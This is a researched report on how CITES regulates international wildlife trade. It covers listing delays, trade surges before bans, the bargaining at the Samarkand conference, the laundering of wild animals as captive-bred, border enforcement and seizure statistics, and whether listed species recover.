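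Frank and Wilcove found that 28 per cent of the species that the Red List identifies as threatened by trade had no CITES protection. According to the University of Chicago's *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process*, 62 per cent either had waited as long as 19 years for a listing or were still waiting, up to 24 years after they were first considered. The most threatened species fared no better. Frank and Wilcove recommended a prompt vote on every species that the Red List identifies as threatened by trade (Princeton University, 2019).

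In a later and larger count, Challender, Cremona and colleagues identified 2,211 threatened or near-threatened species that international trade probably endangers, and 904 of them (41 per cent) were not on any CITES list. Many were fish or tropical trees. They too want members to use the Red List more systematically, but as a way of finding candidates for listing. The Red List has different criteria from CITES, and it does not show whether trade controls would help.

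That is a good reason not to list species automatically. Local and national use threatens four times as many species as international trade does, and a CITES listing may do little for species threatened in that way. The other 1,307 species in the count were already listed, and trade still threatened them. But it is hard to see why members should need 19 years to decide whether a listing would help.

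### The rush before a ban

Traders can expect several months of legal trade after a government proposes a ban. The 150-day deadline and the 90 days after the conference add up to 240 days, not counting the conference itself. Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007), in *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, put the wait at 240 to 420 days and found that legal imports tended to surge during this period when a species was moving to Appendix I.

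Kleinmann's tortoise is a very small species from the eastern Mediterranean coast. In 1994, the year before the ban on its trade took effect, traders sold about 2,800 tortoises, equal to half the estimated adult population, according to The Wire Science's *Are Wildlife Trade Bans Doing the Opposite of What They Intend?* A population that loses half its adults and then grows by 5 per cent a year needs about 14 years to recover, even if nobody takes another animal from the wild.

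Not every surge does this much damage, since traders may be selling stockpiled skins from animals that died long before anyone proposed the ban. The Student Zone's *Wildlife trade bans can increase trading* (2007) notes that researchers still needed fieldwork to learn how the surges affected wild populations.

Some researchers doubt that surges are common. Susan Mainka of IUCN pointed out that a long series of elephant proposals since 1989 had not produced similar jumps in illicit trade (ENN's *Ban on Selling Wildlife May Fuel Trade*). But Rivalan and colleagues measured legal trade, so her example addresses only part of their argument.

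Frank (2018) raised a more serious objection in a summary of his own research. He found little evidence that trade increased before bans, and argued that earlier studies had not allowed for countries joining the treaty over time. New members start reporting their trade, so the recorded total can rise even if actual trade has not grown. Yet *Detecting Trade Spikes Prior to Cites Listings in Reptile Species*, a student thesis that compared species listed at different times, found surges before reptile bans. The evidence for such surges is probably strongest for reptiles.

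### Mammals and reptiles after a ban

In 2022 the economists Hugo Mialon, Tilman Klumpp and Michael Williams published the largest study of what happens to species after a ban. They compared all 41 mammals and 20 reptiles that received CITES bans between 1979 and 2018 with thousands of species that did not. They controlled for income, trade and human population density in the countries where each species lived, and for scientific interest in the species.

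An international trade ban was associated with a fall of up to 17 per cent in the probability that IUCN rated a mammal species endangered or worse, relative to species without a ban. For reptiles, a ban was associated with a rise of up to 42.6 per cent. Clark (2022), in *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals*, reports that only two of the reptiles improved, the American and saltwater crocodiles. Eight others got worse, including Kleinmann's tortoise and the Antsingy leaf chameleon, once a popular pet.

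Mialon and his colleagues think anticipatory trade may explain the difference, because they found that trade surged before the reptile bans but not before the mammal bans. Many of the reptiles were small enough to ship easily, and tortoises and turtles are easier to catch than most mammals. Reptiles in the pet trade are also less likely to survive the journey, so dealers may have to take more of them from the wild to supply the same number of buyers.

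This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Twenty reptiles is a small sample. Members ban trade in species that are already at risk, and the reptiles they chose may have been declining faster than the mammals for other reasons. Mialon and his colleagues also had no historical data on other conservation measures. If governments protected the mammals' habitats around the time of the bans, some of the credit belongs to that protection.

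Mialon's example of three related gazelles shows how hard it is to isolate a ban's effect. Cuvier's gazelle and the slender-horned gazelle were endangered when trade in them was banned in 2007, and IUCN has since moved both to "vulnerable", a less serious category. The Dorcas gazelle received no ban and stayed at "vulnerable". Mialon reads this as evidence that the bans worked, but the Dorcas gazelle started in the better category, and all three are now in the same one. In Samarkand, members added the Dorcas gazelle to Appendix II.

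Bans may still reduce legal trade, despite the reptile result. *CITES and the Zoonotic Disease Content in International Wildlife Trade* estimates that moving a species from Appendix II to Appendix I cuts the number of animals in recorded trade by 58 per cent. The records leave out smuggling, and the reduction may come too late if traders have already taken many of the remaining animals.

Mialon concludes that members should ban trade earlier, when a species is near-threatened and its price is lower. Rivalan also wanted earlier action, so that fewer species would need a ban. Mialon's proposal conflicts with the treaty's test for Appendix I, but members could add species to Appendix II sooner without changing any rules.

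### Bargaining in Samarkand

At the Samarkand conference, 165 members considered about fifty proposals and adopted roughly three-quarters of them. Many passed by consensus. Members decided several of the most disputed ones by secret ballot, which makes it hard for anyone at home to hold a government accountable for its vote.

The vote on the peregrine falcon shows how far members can depart from the biological evidence. Canada proposed moving the bird from Appendix I to Appendix II. BirdLife International, a conservation group, told members that current data still suggested the species was of "least concern" globally, the Red List's safest category. New Zealand offered a compromise that would have kept commercial exports of wild-caught falcons at zero, and Canada's supporters accepted it. The proposal still lost by 74 votes to 61. Opponents, including the European Union, said the global data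 were insufficient, an argument that is easy to make under rules that favour caution.

Tajikistan proposed listing the striped hyena on Appendix I, although the EU, Britain and others said it did not meet the criteria. The vote was 75 to 47 in favor, short of the two-thirds needed. Tajikistan later persuaded the full conference to reopen the question and asked for Appendix II instead, arguing that a listing would help countries collect data on trade. Members accepted this by consensus.

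Commercial interests were most visible in the debates on fish. The EU proposed putting every freshwater eel species on Appendix II. Young eels of different species are hard to tell apart, and the European eel was already on the list. Japan, which eats and imports more eels than any other country, opposed the proposal. Members rejected it by 100 votes to 35, according to *Remember Who Did What*, a Japanese campaign website. They adopted a resolution urging countries to make trade in the listed eels legal, sustainable and traceable, but CITES resolutions are not binding.

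But fishing countries could not block every listing. Japan and China objected that a ban on trade in the oceanic whitetip shark had no scientific justification, and they lost by 110 votes to 22. African members supported the ban as a group. For smoothhounds, a group of small sharks, Brazil made an Appendix II listing easier to accept by delaying it for 18 months. Delays like this give officials time to prepare permits, but they also give traders longer to export without them. Traders have less reason to rush than they would before a ban, because they can keep trading after the listing takes effect.

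Governments asking to sell wildlife products had mixed results. Namibia wanted to sell rhino horn and stored ivory, but members rejected its ivory proposal 81 to 22. Kazakhstan negotiated extra safeguards with the United States, the EU and Britain, then won permission for limited trade in the horn and other products of its saiga antelopes, whose numbers had recovered dramatically. Namibia's supporters also pointed to successful conservation, so a population's recovery doesn't explain the different results. Many members feared that legal sales of ivory and rhino horn would encourage poaching.

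### Should proposals predict the market?

The criteria cover whether a species is in danger and whether trade contributes to the danger, but not how buyers and sellers will respond to a listing. *Think Before You Act*, an article on listing decisions, argues that CITES does not even allow members to consider a decision's effects.

Daniel Challender wants that to change. His review of about two decades of proposals found plenty of biology but little on prices or the size of the market. Only 16 per cent of proposals involved consulting anyone beyond national CITES authorities, and fewer than 1 per cent involved consulting resource users or industry, according to Earthmind's *Can biological evidence alone tell us how wildlife trade policies will work?*

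Challender's example from Samarkand is the seed-finch. Under a ban, captive breeders have to register before they can export birds commercially, and breeding organisations had warned that a listing might increase the pressure on wild finches. Challender argues this is plausible, because registering 37,000 breeding operations will take time and trappers could supply the market in the meantime.

In an older example, the price of rhino horn in South Korea rose by 400 per cent in the two years after a CITES ban, and poaching of black rhinos increased. Africa's black rhinos began to recover only after four Asian countries agreed in 1993 to outlaw their domestic markets for rhino horn (Hiller and 't Sas-Rolfes, 2025, *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures*). Forecasters in 1977 might have identified those markets as a problem.

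The CITES secretariat has replied that collecting so much market data for every threatened species would take too long and cost too much. Mark Jones and Alice Stroud of Born Free, an animal welfare group, defend listings because, they say, a species becomes a conservation priority in its home country once members restrict trade in it. A market forecast could easily miss that benefit. A forecasting requirement could also lengthen the delays that Frank and Wilcove criticised, and give countries with a commercial interest another reason to object.

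The forecasts would also probably be unreliable. Economists still disagree about the effects of the 2008 ivory sale, even with years of carcass counts to study. A government proposing to list an obscure lizard would have far less data.

Challender has suggested that when a full analysis is impossible, proposers should at least identify the main risks and explain how they would monitor and reduce them. This seems reasonable. One of the easier risks to foresee is that traders will rush to export animals before the ban takes effect, which they probably will if the animals are small, valuable and easy to catch. If the species is already on Appendix II, exporting countries can refuse permits until then. An unlisted species has no CITES permits to refuse, so its home country would have to restrict exports under its own laws.

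Members have not agreed on how to manage these waiting periods. In Samarkand they asked the Standing Committee to keep working on draft guidance for species that move from one list to another. They are due to consider the draft at the next conference, which will take place in Panama in 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species*.

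## Passing illegal wildlife off as legal, 1980s to 2026

Once CITES lists a species, exporters need papers for it, and some traders get those papers by lying about where an animal came from. Sellers of egret feathers told a similar lie when they called their stock "moulted plumes", but they only had to convince shoppers. Traders who launder wildlife today have to get past the officials who issue and check permits.

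### How traders launder wildlife

Much laundering relies on false claims of captive breeding, because CITES and many national laws treat captive-bred animals more leniently than wild ones. A CITES permit carries a source code, such as W for an animal from the wild or C for one bred in captivity. To use C, a breeder must have acquired the parent animals lawfully and be able to breed a second generation. A trader who declares a wild animal as C can avoid a harvest quota and sometimes a complete ban.

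Traders also lie about the country of origin. Ecuador has authorised no exports of Galápagos iguanas since CITES listed them in Appendix II in 1975, according to Robin des Bois' *Review of Tuesday December 2 and Wednesday December 3, 2025* (2025). Yet CITES has recorded trade in "captive-bred" ones, with Uganda among the main exporters, so someone must have smuggled their ancestors off the islands. Preliminary research cited in a CITES document suggests that traders sent live geckos from Laos to Indonesia and Malaysia, possibly to farms that then exported them as their own.

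Some traders use a genuine permit for the wrong animals. They reuse an old permit or get a blank one from a careless or corrupt official, as exporters in Thailand did before 1991. Others name the wrong species, which is easy when species look alike, as young eels do. Dealers can also mix new goods into old stock, as ivory traders did in 1986 when they registered recently poached tusks.

These lies are hard to undo later. The Basel Institute on Governance notes that once traffickers have moved an animal out of its home country, others can often trade it freely, even if catching and exporting it was a crime there.

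### Green pythons from New Guinea

Green pythons are small tree snakes from New Guinea, nearby islands and northern Australia. They hatch bright yellow or red and later turn green, which makes them popular pets. Indonesia protects wild green pythons and allows only captive-bred ones to be exported. Around 2010, it exported more green pythons as captive-bred than any other species.

To find out where these snakes came from, Jessica Lyons and Daniel Natusch surveyed wildlife traders in the Indonesian provinces of Maluku, West Papua and Papua between August 2009 and April 2011. They recorded 4,227 illegally caught green pythons and traced snakes from the point of capture to breeding farms in Jakarta, which were going to export them as pets (*Wildlife laundering through breeding farms*, 2011).

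Lyons and Natusch visited 13 traders a total of 94 times, according to Waller and Lichtschein's *Green python Morelia viridis* (2015). One trader on the island of Biak had about nine in ten of the green pythons. Lyons and Natusch combined their counts with the traders' monthly estimates and calculated that collectors caught at least 5,337 green pythons a year. They concluded that at least 80 per cent of Indonesia's exports of the species came from the wild.

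The 80 per cent figure is less certain than the laundering. It implies total exports of up to about 6,700 snakes a year, but importing countries recorded only about 4,000. Some snakes may have died before export or stayed in Indonesia, and the traders' estimates may have been too high. Still, the estimated wild catch was larger than the whole recorded trade, so genuine breeders can't have supplied much of that trade unless a great many wild snakes died on the way.

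The harm to the species was mostly local. On Biak, adults fell from 37 per cent of the catch in 2009 to 21 per cent in 2011, and the trader there said the snakes had become scarcer over ten years. Waller and Lichtschein point out that the population might have stabilised with more young snakes, and do not think trade at this level threatens the species as a whole.

Lyons and Natusch concluded that breeding snakes cost the farms more than laundering wild ones, as Mongabay's *Snake laundering rampant in the Indonesian reptile export market* (2011) reported. A captive female lays about one clutch a year, of 10 to 30 eggs, and the owner then has to feed and house the young. Local people usually come across wild pythons while they are in the forest for another reason.

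### Three million geckos

The tokay gecko is a large lizard that lives in and around houses across South-East Asia. Some people keep it as a pet, but many more geckos are dried for use in traditional medicine. In March 2014 Indonesia's forestry ministry allowed six companies to export more than three million live captive-bred tokay geckos for the pet trade.

Vincent Nijman and Chris Shepherd checked whether this was possible. The most animals that a farm can sell in a year is

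F × y × s − r

F is the number of breeding females, y is the number of young each produces in a year, s is the share of young that survive to be sold, and r is the number the farm keeps to replace old breeding animals. If the farm declares more exports than this, some of the animals must have come from elsewhere.

Nijman and Shepherd (2015), in *Adding up the numbers*, chose values from breeders' manuals and experts that favoured the companies. A female lays four clutches of two eggs a year, and they assumed that every egg hatches and every hatchling survives. A farm with 140,000 females would then produce

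140,000 × 8 × 1 = 1,120,000 geckos a year

That is enough to export a million and keep 120,000 in reserve. If half the young died, the farm would need 280,000 females for the same output.

Even with no deaths, the farm would also need 14,000 males, 30,000 incubation containers and 266,000 cages. Stacked two metres high, the cages would fill a building the size of almost five football pitches. Feeding the geckos would take about 50 people working ten hours a day, every day of the year, and cleaning the cages once a month would take another 150. One company had permission to export a million geckos and another 980,000. Shepherd said farms of this size would be visible from space, according to Mongabay's *Amid fuzzy data, scientists urge monitoring of Hong Kong's tokay gecko trade* (2025).

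The prices make large-scale breeding even less likely. In 2014 an exporter could sell a live adult gecko for about $2.30 wholesale and had to pay a quarantine fee of $0.43. That left less than $1.90 to cover shipping and a year of food, housing and labour. Dried geckos sold for only about $0.20 each. One company bought wild ones for $0.16 each and could profit only because it killed and dried them within a week.

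The four companies with the largest quotas had a history in the dried trade and were not known to have sold pets. Nijman and Shepherd concluded that the companies were using breeding permits to launder wild geckos, which they then exported dead. The evidence is mostly arithmetic and information from traders, but farm visits also support the conclusion. TRAFFIC's *Wildlife trade from ASEAN to EU* drew on visits to every registered reptile farm in Indonesia and found that most companies did not appear to breed most of their species in commercial numbers.

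Permission to export three million geckos does not show how many were exported. *Evaluation on the Legal Trade of Tokay gecko* (Kurniawan, Hamidy and Ardiantoro, 2021) later examined government records for 2013 to 2018. Exporters declared 97,146 wild geckos, always within the quota, and 6,965,000 captive-bred ones. The captive-bred figure averages about 1.16 million a year, which would take at least 145,000 breeding females. It is also close to the 1.2 million wild geckos that three Javanese traders exported in 2006, far above their quota. Exporters may still have been shipping mostly wild geckos and declaring them as captive-bred.

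The Indonesian government should have caught some of these problems when it set breeding quotas, because it uses a calculation like Nijman and Shepherd's. In *Biological parameters used in setting captive-breeding quotas for Indonesia's breeding facilities*, Janssen and Chng (2017) checked the quotas for 2016 and found that 38 of the 129 species had quotas higher than the government's own figures allowed.

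### CITES reviews the breeders

In 2016 CITES members created a regular review of captive-breeding claims, largely because so much trade had shifted from wild to captive-bred animals (CITES's *Review of Resolution Conf. 17.7 (Rev. CoP18)* (2024)). Analysts search five years of trade records for warning signs such as sudden increases, a switch from wild to captive-bred codes, and exports of a foreign species from a country that never reported importing any parents. In 2022 members added species known to be difficult to breed.

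The treaty's Animals Committee then chooses cases, each covering one species in one country, and sends questions to that country's government. If the answers are poor, the Standing Committee can recommend changes. As a last resort, under CITES's *Resolution Conf. 17.7 (Rev. CoP19)*, it can ask all members to stop trading in that species with that country.

The first two rounds covered 44 cases, and 14 were still open in November 2024. Three of those dated from 2017. They concerned African spurred tortoises from Benin, Mali and Togo, and none of the three governments had replied to the latest request for information. The committee dropped Indonesia's tokay geckos from the review in July 2024 (CITES's *Implementation of Resolution Conf. 17.7 (Rev. CoP19)* (2025)).

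The most serious case concerned long-tailed macaques, monkeys that laboratories use in medical research. The committee cleared Cambodia's macaque farms in the first round but selected them again in 2023. The United States, which had been investigating the trade, supplied an analysis of how many monkeys the farms could produce. The CITES secretariat reported that output at five of the six farms looked too high to be biologically possible. Importing countries had also recorded more monkeys arriving than Cambodia reported exporting.

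Cambodia replied that good food, clean cages and early weaning allowed a female to have up to three young in two years. By its own figures, three is a maximum rather than a typical number. Pregnancy lasts about 165 days and the farms wean the young after at least 100 days, so even a female that conceived again on the day of weaning would average about 2.75 births in two years. The secretariat recommended that members suspend the trade until Cambodia explained the numbers and showed how it prevented laundering.

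The review is slow and relies heavily on answers from governments that may have approved the false claims. But it makes those governments answer questions about numbers that importing countries might otherwise accept. In July 2026 the Animals Committee chose 20 new cases, including supposedly captive-bred animals that India had imported from Syria, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Venezuela, according to *What happens in-between CITES CoPs*, a report by the European zoo association EAZA.

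### Testing the animal

A capacity check can show that a farm is exporting too many animals, but not which ones are wild. *Methodologies for differentiating between wild and captive-bred CITES-listed snakes* (Lyons and Natusch, 2015) compared eight ways to test individual snakes or mark them at birth.

Wild snakes often have scars and ticks, but a snake from a badly run farm can look just as unhealthy. Some internal parasites are better evidence that a snake was caught in the wild, because they have to pass through another animal, such as a snail, before they can infect a snake. A farm snake that eats only laboratory rats should never have them.

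Officials can also inject a microchip into each young snake at the farm. A chip costs $7 to $12, which may be reasonable for a valuable python but is several times the price of a tokay gecko. If the chip sits just under the skin, a dishonest breeder can cut it out and put it into a wild snake.

Checking eggshells is cheaper. Each hatchling leaves one shell, so a farm that claims to have bred 500 pythons should have 500 shells. Lyons and Natusch (2011) measured 139 shells from five python species and could tell the species apart by the shells' size and shape. Officials in Thailand and Vietnam have used eggs or shells to check claims about Burmese pythons. But if a hatchling dies, the farm can use its shell to pass off a wild snake as captive-bred.

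Lyons and Natusch gave their highest score for reliability to breeding unusual colours, such as albinos, that rarely occur in the wild. An inspector can check these at a glance. But many buyers want a natural-looking snake, and green python collectors particularly value the colour forms of certain islands.

DNA tests can check whether a young snake's supposed parents are its real ones. A snake inherits half its DNA from each parent, so at every tested point it must carry one version that its mother has and one that its father has. Suppose an unrelated snake matches a given pair half the time at each point. With ten points, it would match that pair by chance about once in 1,000 tests. But if the farm has 100 breeding pairs, the chance that it matches at least one of them is about 9 per cent. With 20 points, that chance falls to about one in 10,000. The test also needs DNA from every breeding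 animal, and the breeder has to hand over the right samples.

DNA can also test a claimed country of origin. In 2004 Samuel Wasser and colleagues published a genetic map of Africa's elephants that placed half of the test samples within 500 kilometres of their true location and 80 per cent within 932 kilometres. That is accurate enough to distinguish East African from West African ivory, but often too rough to identify a country.

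Stable isotopes are forms of an element that differ slightly in mass. Their proportions in an animal's body depend on what it ate and drank, so measuring them may distinguish a farmed snake from a wild one, even after it has become leather or meat. Lyons and Natusch thought the method was promising but might be too slow and expensive for some trades.

The usefulness of any such test depends on the share of wild animals in the shipment. A test might detect 90 per cent of wild snakes but wrongly flag 5 per cent of captive-bred ones. If 800 snakes in a shipment of 1,000 were wild, it would flag 720 of them and only 10 captive-bred ones. If only 10 were wild, it would flag 9 of them and about 50 captive-bred ones, so most of the flagged snakes would be legal. Tests like this work best on farms that inspectors already have good reason to suspect.

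### Crocodile skins and vicuña wool

In some trades, legal sales seem to have helped the species. The best-known examples are crocodile skins and the wool of the vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama.

Hunters had badly depleted many crocodile species by the 1960s. Several countries banned hunting, then allowed limited hunting or farming as numbers recovered. In 1992 CITES members adopted a common system of tags for crocodile, alligator and caiman skins. The exporter fixes a numbered, non-reusable plastic tag to each skin. The tag shows the species and country of origin, and the permit lists its number. If a country issues 5,000 tags, traders who want to export 6,000 skins openly have to forge 1,000.

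The trade is large. Exporters in Africa shipped 1,418,487 Nile crocodile skins between 2006 and 2015, according to TRAFFIC's *Reptiles and amphibians*.

The tags can't be the whole explanation, because numbers on tusks had failed to control the ivory trade a few years earlier. A carver who cuts up a tusk removes its number and keeps most of its value. Makers of crocodile handbags, by contrast, want large, undamaged skins, and fairly few tanneries prepare most of the expensive ones. Officials can concentrate on those tanneries, which also want a steady supply and have a lot to lose from a scandal.

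Crocodile farming is also profitable. A female lays dozens of eggs at a time, few of which would survive to adulthood in the wild, and a good skin is worth many times as much as a gecko. Louisiana gives landowners alligator hunting tags according to how much suitable marsh they own. Farmers also pay landowners for the right to collect eggs, so a landowner who drains the marsh loses income from both.

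The vicuña lives high in the Andes and has some of the finest wool of any animal. Hunters shot it for its fleece until perhaps 10,000 were left in the 1960s. The Andean governments agreed to stop the trade, and CITES put the species on Appendix I in 1975. From 1987, CITES members let trade resume in wool from some populations, provided it came from live animals. Villagers drive the herds into pens, shear them and let them go. In Peru and Bolivia, local communities have the right to sell the wool, and a few luxury textile companies buy most of it. There are now several hundred thousand vicuñas.

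Sales don't explain the whole recovery, since the population had already grown to many tens of thousands while the trade was closed. But they did give communities a reason to report poachers and to tolerate the animals, which compete with their livestock for grass. Poaching continues, and it is hard to tell from cleaned wool whether the vicuña was alive when it was shorn. Communities also receive only a small part of the retail price of a vicuña coat.

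Inspectors and local people have advantages in both trades that they lack in the gecko trade. A few companies handle most of the product, and officials can count it at a tannery or a shearing. Legal production also costs little enough to compete with poaching. The Indonesian collector who sells a wild gecko for $0.16, by contrast, has no share in next year's geckos and no right to keep other collectors away.

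The trade in reticulated python skins is somewhere in between. Indonesia allows hunters to take 175,000 wild pythons a year, all longer than 240 centimetres, and inspectors monitor the catch at skin-processing sites. About 190,000 people take part, according to CITES's *Reticulated Python Harvest and Trade in Indonesia* (2022), and roughly half of the $15 million in annual export value stays in rural areas. Divided evenly, the whole $15 million would be about $80 a person a year. That is useful money in a poor village but may not be enough to persuade many people to protect a forest.

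### Whether to close the legal trade

Some conservationists think a legal trade will always hide an illegal one, because customs officers can't investigate the history of every animal. Nijman and Shepherd asked Indonesia to cancel its gecko-breeding permits for this reason. Without a legal captive-bred trade, an exporter could not account for a million geckos by claiming they were legally bred.

Others reply that if people can't sell an animal lawfully, they have less reason to protect it or its habitat. Southern African governments have long made this case for elephants and rhinos, and many landowners there have a legal right to use the wildlife on their land. Challender and colleagues want CITES to support legal and traceable trade and give more attention to the people who live with the animals. Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20* reports that members meeting in Samarkand rejected Zimbabwe's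 proposal for an advisory committee on those people.

Suspending a trade doesn't necessarily end it. CITES suspended Indonesia's trade in oriental rat snakes from 1993 to 2005, but TRAFFIC cites reports that exporters still shipped 50,000 to 100,000 skins a year. The last quota before the suspension was 200,000, and real exports had been higher than Indonesia reported, so the suspension probably reduced the trade by at least half. Whether that was enough depends on how many snakes could be taken without depleting the wild population.

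For green pythons, Waller and Lichtschein suggest a legal wild harvest with size limits and a levy to pay for monitoring. They argue that legalizing the harvest would do little extra harm, because collectors already take the snakes, and that officials would at least learn how many are taken. But hobbyists often prefer captive-bred snakes, which tend to be healthier, so dealers would still have a reason to call a wild python captive-bred even if they could export it legally as wild-caught.

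An expert interviewed for *Wildlife Farms, Stigma and Harm* called good governance "*the* prerequisite" for a farm to help wild animals. The expert said, for example, that Americans eat far more farmed salmon than they used to, but that strong regulation has protected wild salmon. This condition is hard to meet because many of the countries where traders launder wildlife lack the staff to inspect their farms.

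The claim that bans destroy the incentive to protect animals also needs better evidence. The *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures* examined 46 studies from southern Africa and found little research on how international restrictions affect local incomes or how people then treat wildlife.

Until researchers fill that gap, the case for closing a trade is strongest where few honest sellers would suffer. If Indonesia stopped issuing permits for captive-bred geckos, very few real breeders would lose their livelihoods. A ban on vicuña wool, by contrast, would take money from the villages that guard the herds, while poachers could keep selling to their existing buyers.

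## Wildlife enforcement at borders, 1975 to 2026

A CITES permit protects a species only if someone checks the permit against the goods. Customs officers do most of this checking, and they must also look for smuggled wildlife that has no papers. They have plenty of other work. The World Customs Organization (2026) lists the environment as an enforcement area alongside drugs, money laundering, intellectual property, health, security and tax revenue.

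### What a customs officer can check

An officer usually sees a declaration before the goods. It names the sender, the receiver and the contents, and gives a product code from the Harmonized System, an international classification that customs services share. Heid and Márquez-Ramos point out that the codes do not distinguish species. One code covers all live reptiles, for example, so an officer can use it to find a crate of tortoises but not to tell whether they need a permit. A smuggler can also declare the tortoises as something else.

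Officers can open only a small share of shipments. They choose which ones using risk profiles, which are sets of warning signs such as an odd route, a new exporter or a weight that doesn't match the declared goods. Imagine a port that handles 10,000 containers a day, ten of them with illegal wildlife inside, and has enough staff to open 50. If officers choose at random, they will find an illegal container about once every 20 days. If a profile picks out 500 containers that include six of the ten, officers who open 50 of those will find one roughly every other day. But they won't open the other four, and traffickers will try to learn what the profile misses.

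X-ray scanners let officers look into a container without unloading it. The image shows shapes and densities, so tusks may stand out among sacks of beans, but rosewood logs among other logs probably won't. Dogs can learn the smell of ivory or pangolin scales and search a row of suitcases quickly, but they can't tell a legal skin from an illegal one. Somebody still has to open the crate, count the contents and identify the species. This can take hours and may need a specialist, and live animals can die in the meantime.

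### What seizures measure

A seizure is recorded only when someone ships wildlife, a law prohibits the shipment, an officer finds it and an official reports it. A rise in recorded seizures may reflect a change in any of these.

The largest collection of seizure records comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). Its *World Wildlife Crime Report 2024* covers more than 140,000 seizures between 2015 and 2021, involving about 4,000 species. Officers counted 13 million seized items and recorded more than 16,000 tonnes of other goods by weight. The 2024 report is still the latest edition, and UNODC's *Upcoming publications* lists the next for early 2027.

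A change in the rules can affect these figures. South American cedar went onto Appendix II in August 2020, and one country made very large seizures of the timber in 2020 and 2021. Loggers may have been cutting just as much cedar before the listing, but officers had less reason to seize it. Coral seizures, by contrast, fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officers often take coral from tourists at airports, and the number of air passengers fell by more than 60 per cent in 2020.

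Where seizures are recorded depends partly on where policing is stronger. Countries in Europe and Oceania made about half of the recorded seizures, while those in Africa made the fewest. 't Sas-Rolfes and colleagues warn that seizure data are biased towards richer countries, which can afford better enforcement and reporting, and that officers may miss products that are low-priority or easy to hide.

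A count of seizures gives a tourist's piece of coral the same weight as a container of pangolin scales. UNODC therefore also weights seizures by approximate price, and by this measure Asia and Africa are the most important regions. Corals made up the largest share of records, at 16 per cent, but the leading groups by value were cedar and related trees (24 per cent), rosewood (18 per cent), and rhinos and pangolins (14 per cent each). The weighting is incomplete because UNODC had usable prices for only about half of the records.

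UNODC also compares seizures with legal trade to measure progress towards the UN's goal of ending wildlife trafficking. By value, seizures made up 0.5 to 1.1 per cent of recorded wildlife trade between 2016 and 2019, and 1.4 to 1.9 per cent in 2020 and 2021. The increase is poor evidence that smuggling grew, because much of it is explained by the cedar seizures and a drop in legal trade.

### Correcting the ivory figures

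The most serious attempt to correct for these biases is the Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS), which TRAFFIC manages for CITES. By July 2020 it held 27,961 records of ivory seizures made since 1989, according to TRAFFIC (2020). The number of seizures that a country reports depends on three things:

reported seizures = T × s × r

The number of seizures a government reports depends on how many illegal shipments there are, what share of them officers seize and what share of those seizures the government reports. Suppose two countries each report 20 seizures. If the first seizes 20 per cent of illegal shipments and reports every seizure, it had 100 illegal shipments. If the second seizes 5 per cent and reports half of its seizures, it had 800.

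Nobody knows the true values of s and r, so ETIS estimates them from other information. One indicator of s compares a country's seizures with those that other countries make further along the route. If a country seizes 30 ivory shipments and others later catch 10 that came through it, its score is 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.75. If it seizes 5 and others catch 35, its score is 0.125, which suggests its officers are missing many shipments.

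*A Review on ETIS* (2021), by IWMC, a group that favours the sustainable use of wildlife, accepts that this ratio can describe enforcement in countries of origin but calls the method error-prone. The ratio is less reliable in countries where ivory reaches its final buyers. Little of that ivory leaves again for other countries to seize, so even a careless customs service could get a high score.

The correction also depends on governments sending their records. In 2020 several important members had not supplied data for 2018 and 2019, so TRAFFIC published only uncorrected totals. TRAFFIC's *Elephant Trade Information System (ETIS) Data Collection and Processing* records that members have also questioned the use of seizure reports from outside their official CITES authorities. Even with complete data, ETIS can estimate whether illegal trade is rising or falling, but not how much ivory smugglers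 move. Researchers can say far less about illegal trade in most other species.

### Routes and transit countries

Routes are harder to establish than quantities, because a seizure record may show only where officers found the goods. That place could be the source, the final market or somewhere in between. By value, 56 per cent of the seizures in UNODC's data had no known shipping origin. The largest known origins were sub-Saharan Africa (19 per cent) and South Asia (9 per cent). Officers made seizures in 162 countries and territories, and another 82 appeared in the records as part of the trade.

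In transit countries, traffickers may store goods, process them or combine small lots into larger ones. UNODC interviewed people in the Nigerian trade and found loosely connected businesspeople who arranged transport for both legal and illegal goods. They paid local people to collect wildlife and sent it abroad through their existing freight networks, so customs officers may not be able to tell them from other exporters.

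Processing can also put goods beyond the reach of the law. UNODC gives the example of timber that is cut illegally in one country, made into furniture in a second, and sold in a third, where officials have no legal basis to intervene. Australia and the United States, through its Lacey Act, can act on wildlife offences committed abroad, but many countries have no such law.

Officials in a transit country also have less reason to search shipments for wildlife. The species may not live there, its buyers may be elsewhere, and every search delays the port's legitimate customers. If inspections become stricter, traffickers can often use another port.

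### Comparing exporters' and importers' records

Researchers can use trade records to find signs of smuggling that officers missed at the border. They can compare CITES members' annual reports with each other, and a country's CITES records with its general customs statistics. The CITES Trade Database had more than 18 million records by 2019.

When export and import records differ, researchers have to rule out innocent explanations before drawing conclusions. For example, an exporter might record 12,000 lizard skins while the importer records 9,000 skins and 1,500 kilograms of leather. If each skin weighs half a kilogram, the leather accounts for the missing 3,000. 't Sas-Rolfes and colleagues list inconsistent codes and units among the main weaknesses of the data.

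Dates cause mismatches too, because goods that leave in December may arrive in January and count towards the next year. If skins travel through Singapore, the importer might record the source as either Singapore or the country where hunters caught the lizards. Some governments record the permits they issued, while others record the goods that crossed the border. Heid and Márquez-Ramos add that no clear rules exist for turning permit records into trade volumes.

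The direction of a gap between export and import records can help explain it. If the exporter reports more, unused permits can explain the difference. If the importer reports more, as with Cambodia's macaques, somebody may have forged permits or shipped more animals than the permits allowed. Comparing records works best on illegal goods that travel with papers, because a shipment that nobody declared at either end leaves no gap.

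### Do listed species recover?

CITES aims to keep species alive, so seizures and trade records are only indirect evidence of whether it works. Heid and Márquez-Ramos instead used the wildlife counts behind the Living Planet Index, which the conservation group WWF began in 1997. Their sample has 10,794 populations (each being one species in one place) of 3,385 vertebrate species in 185 countries, with counts from between 1950 and 2015.

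They could not simply compare listed species with unlisted ones, because members tend to list animals that are already in trouble. Instead they compared each population with itself before and after its species went onto Appendix I or II, then checked how populations of other species changed over the same years. In simplified form, their equation is

ln N = a + t + b × L

N is the population size, and ln is the natural logarithm, which lets the equation measure percentage changes. The term a is a constant for each population that accounts for lasting differences between populations. The term t accounts for changes that affect all species in a given year. L is 1 once CITES has listed the species and 0 before that, so b measures the effect of listing. The estimate of b was 0.184, which means that listed populations were about 20 per cent larger than they would have been without listing.

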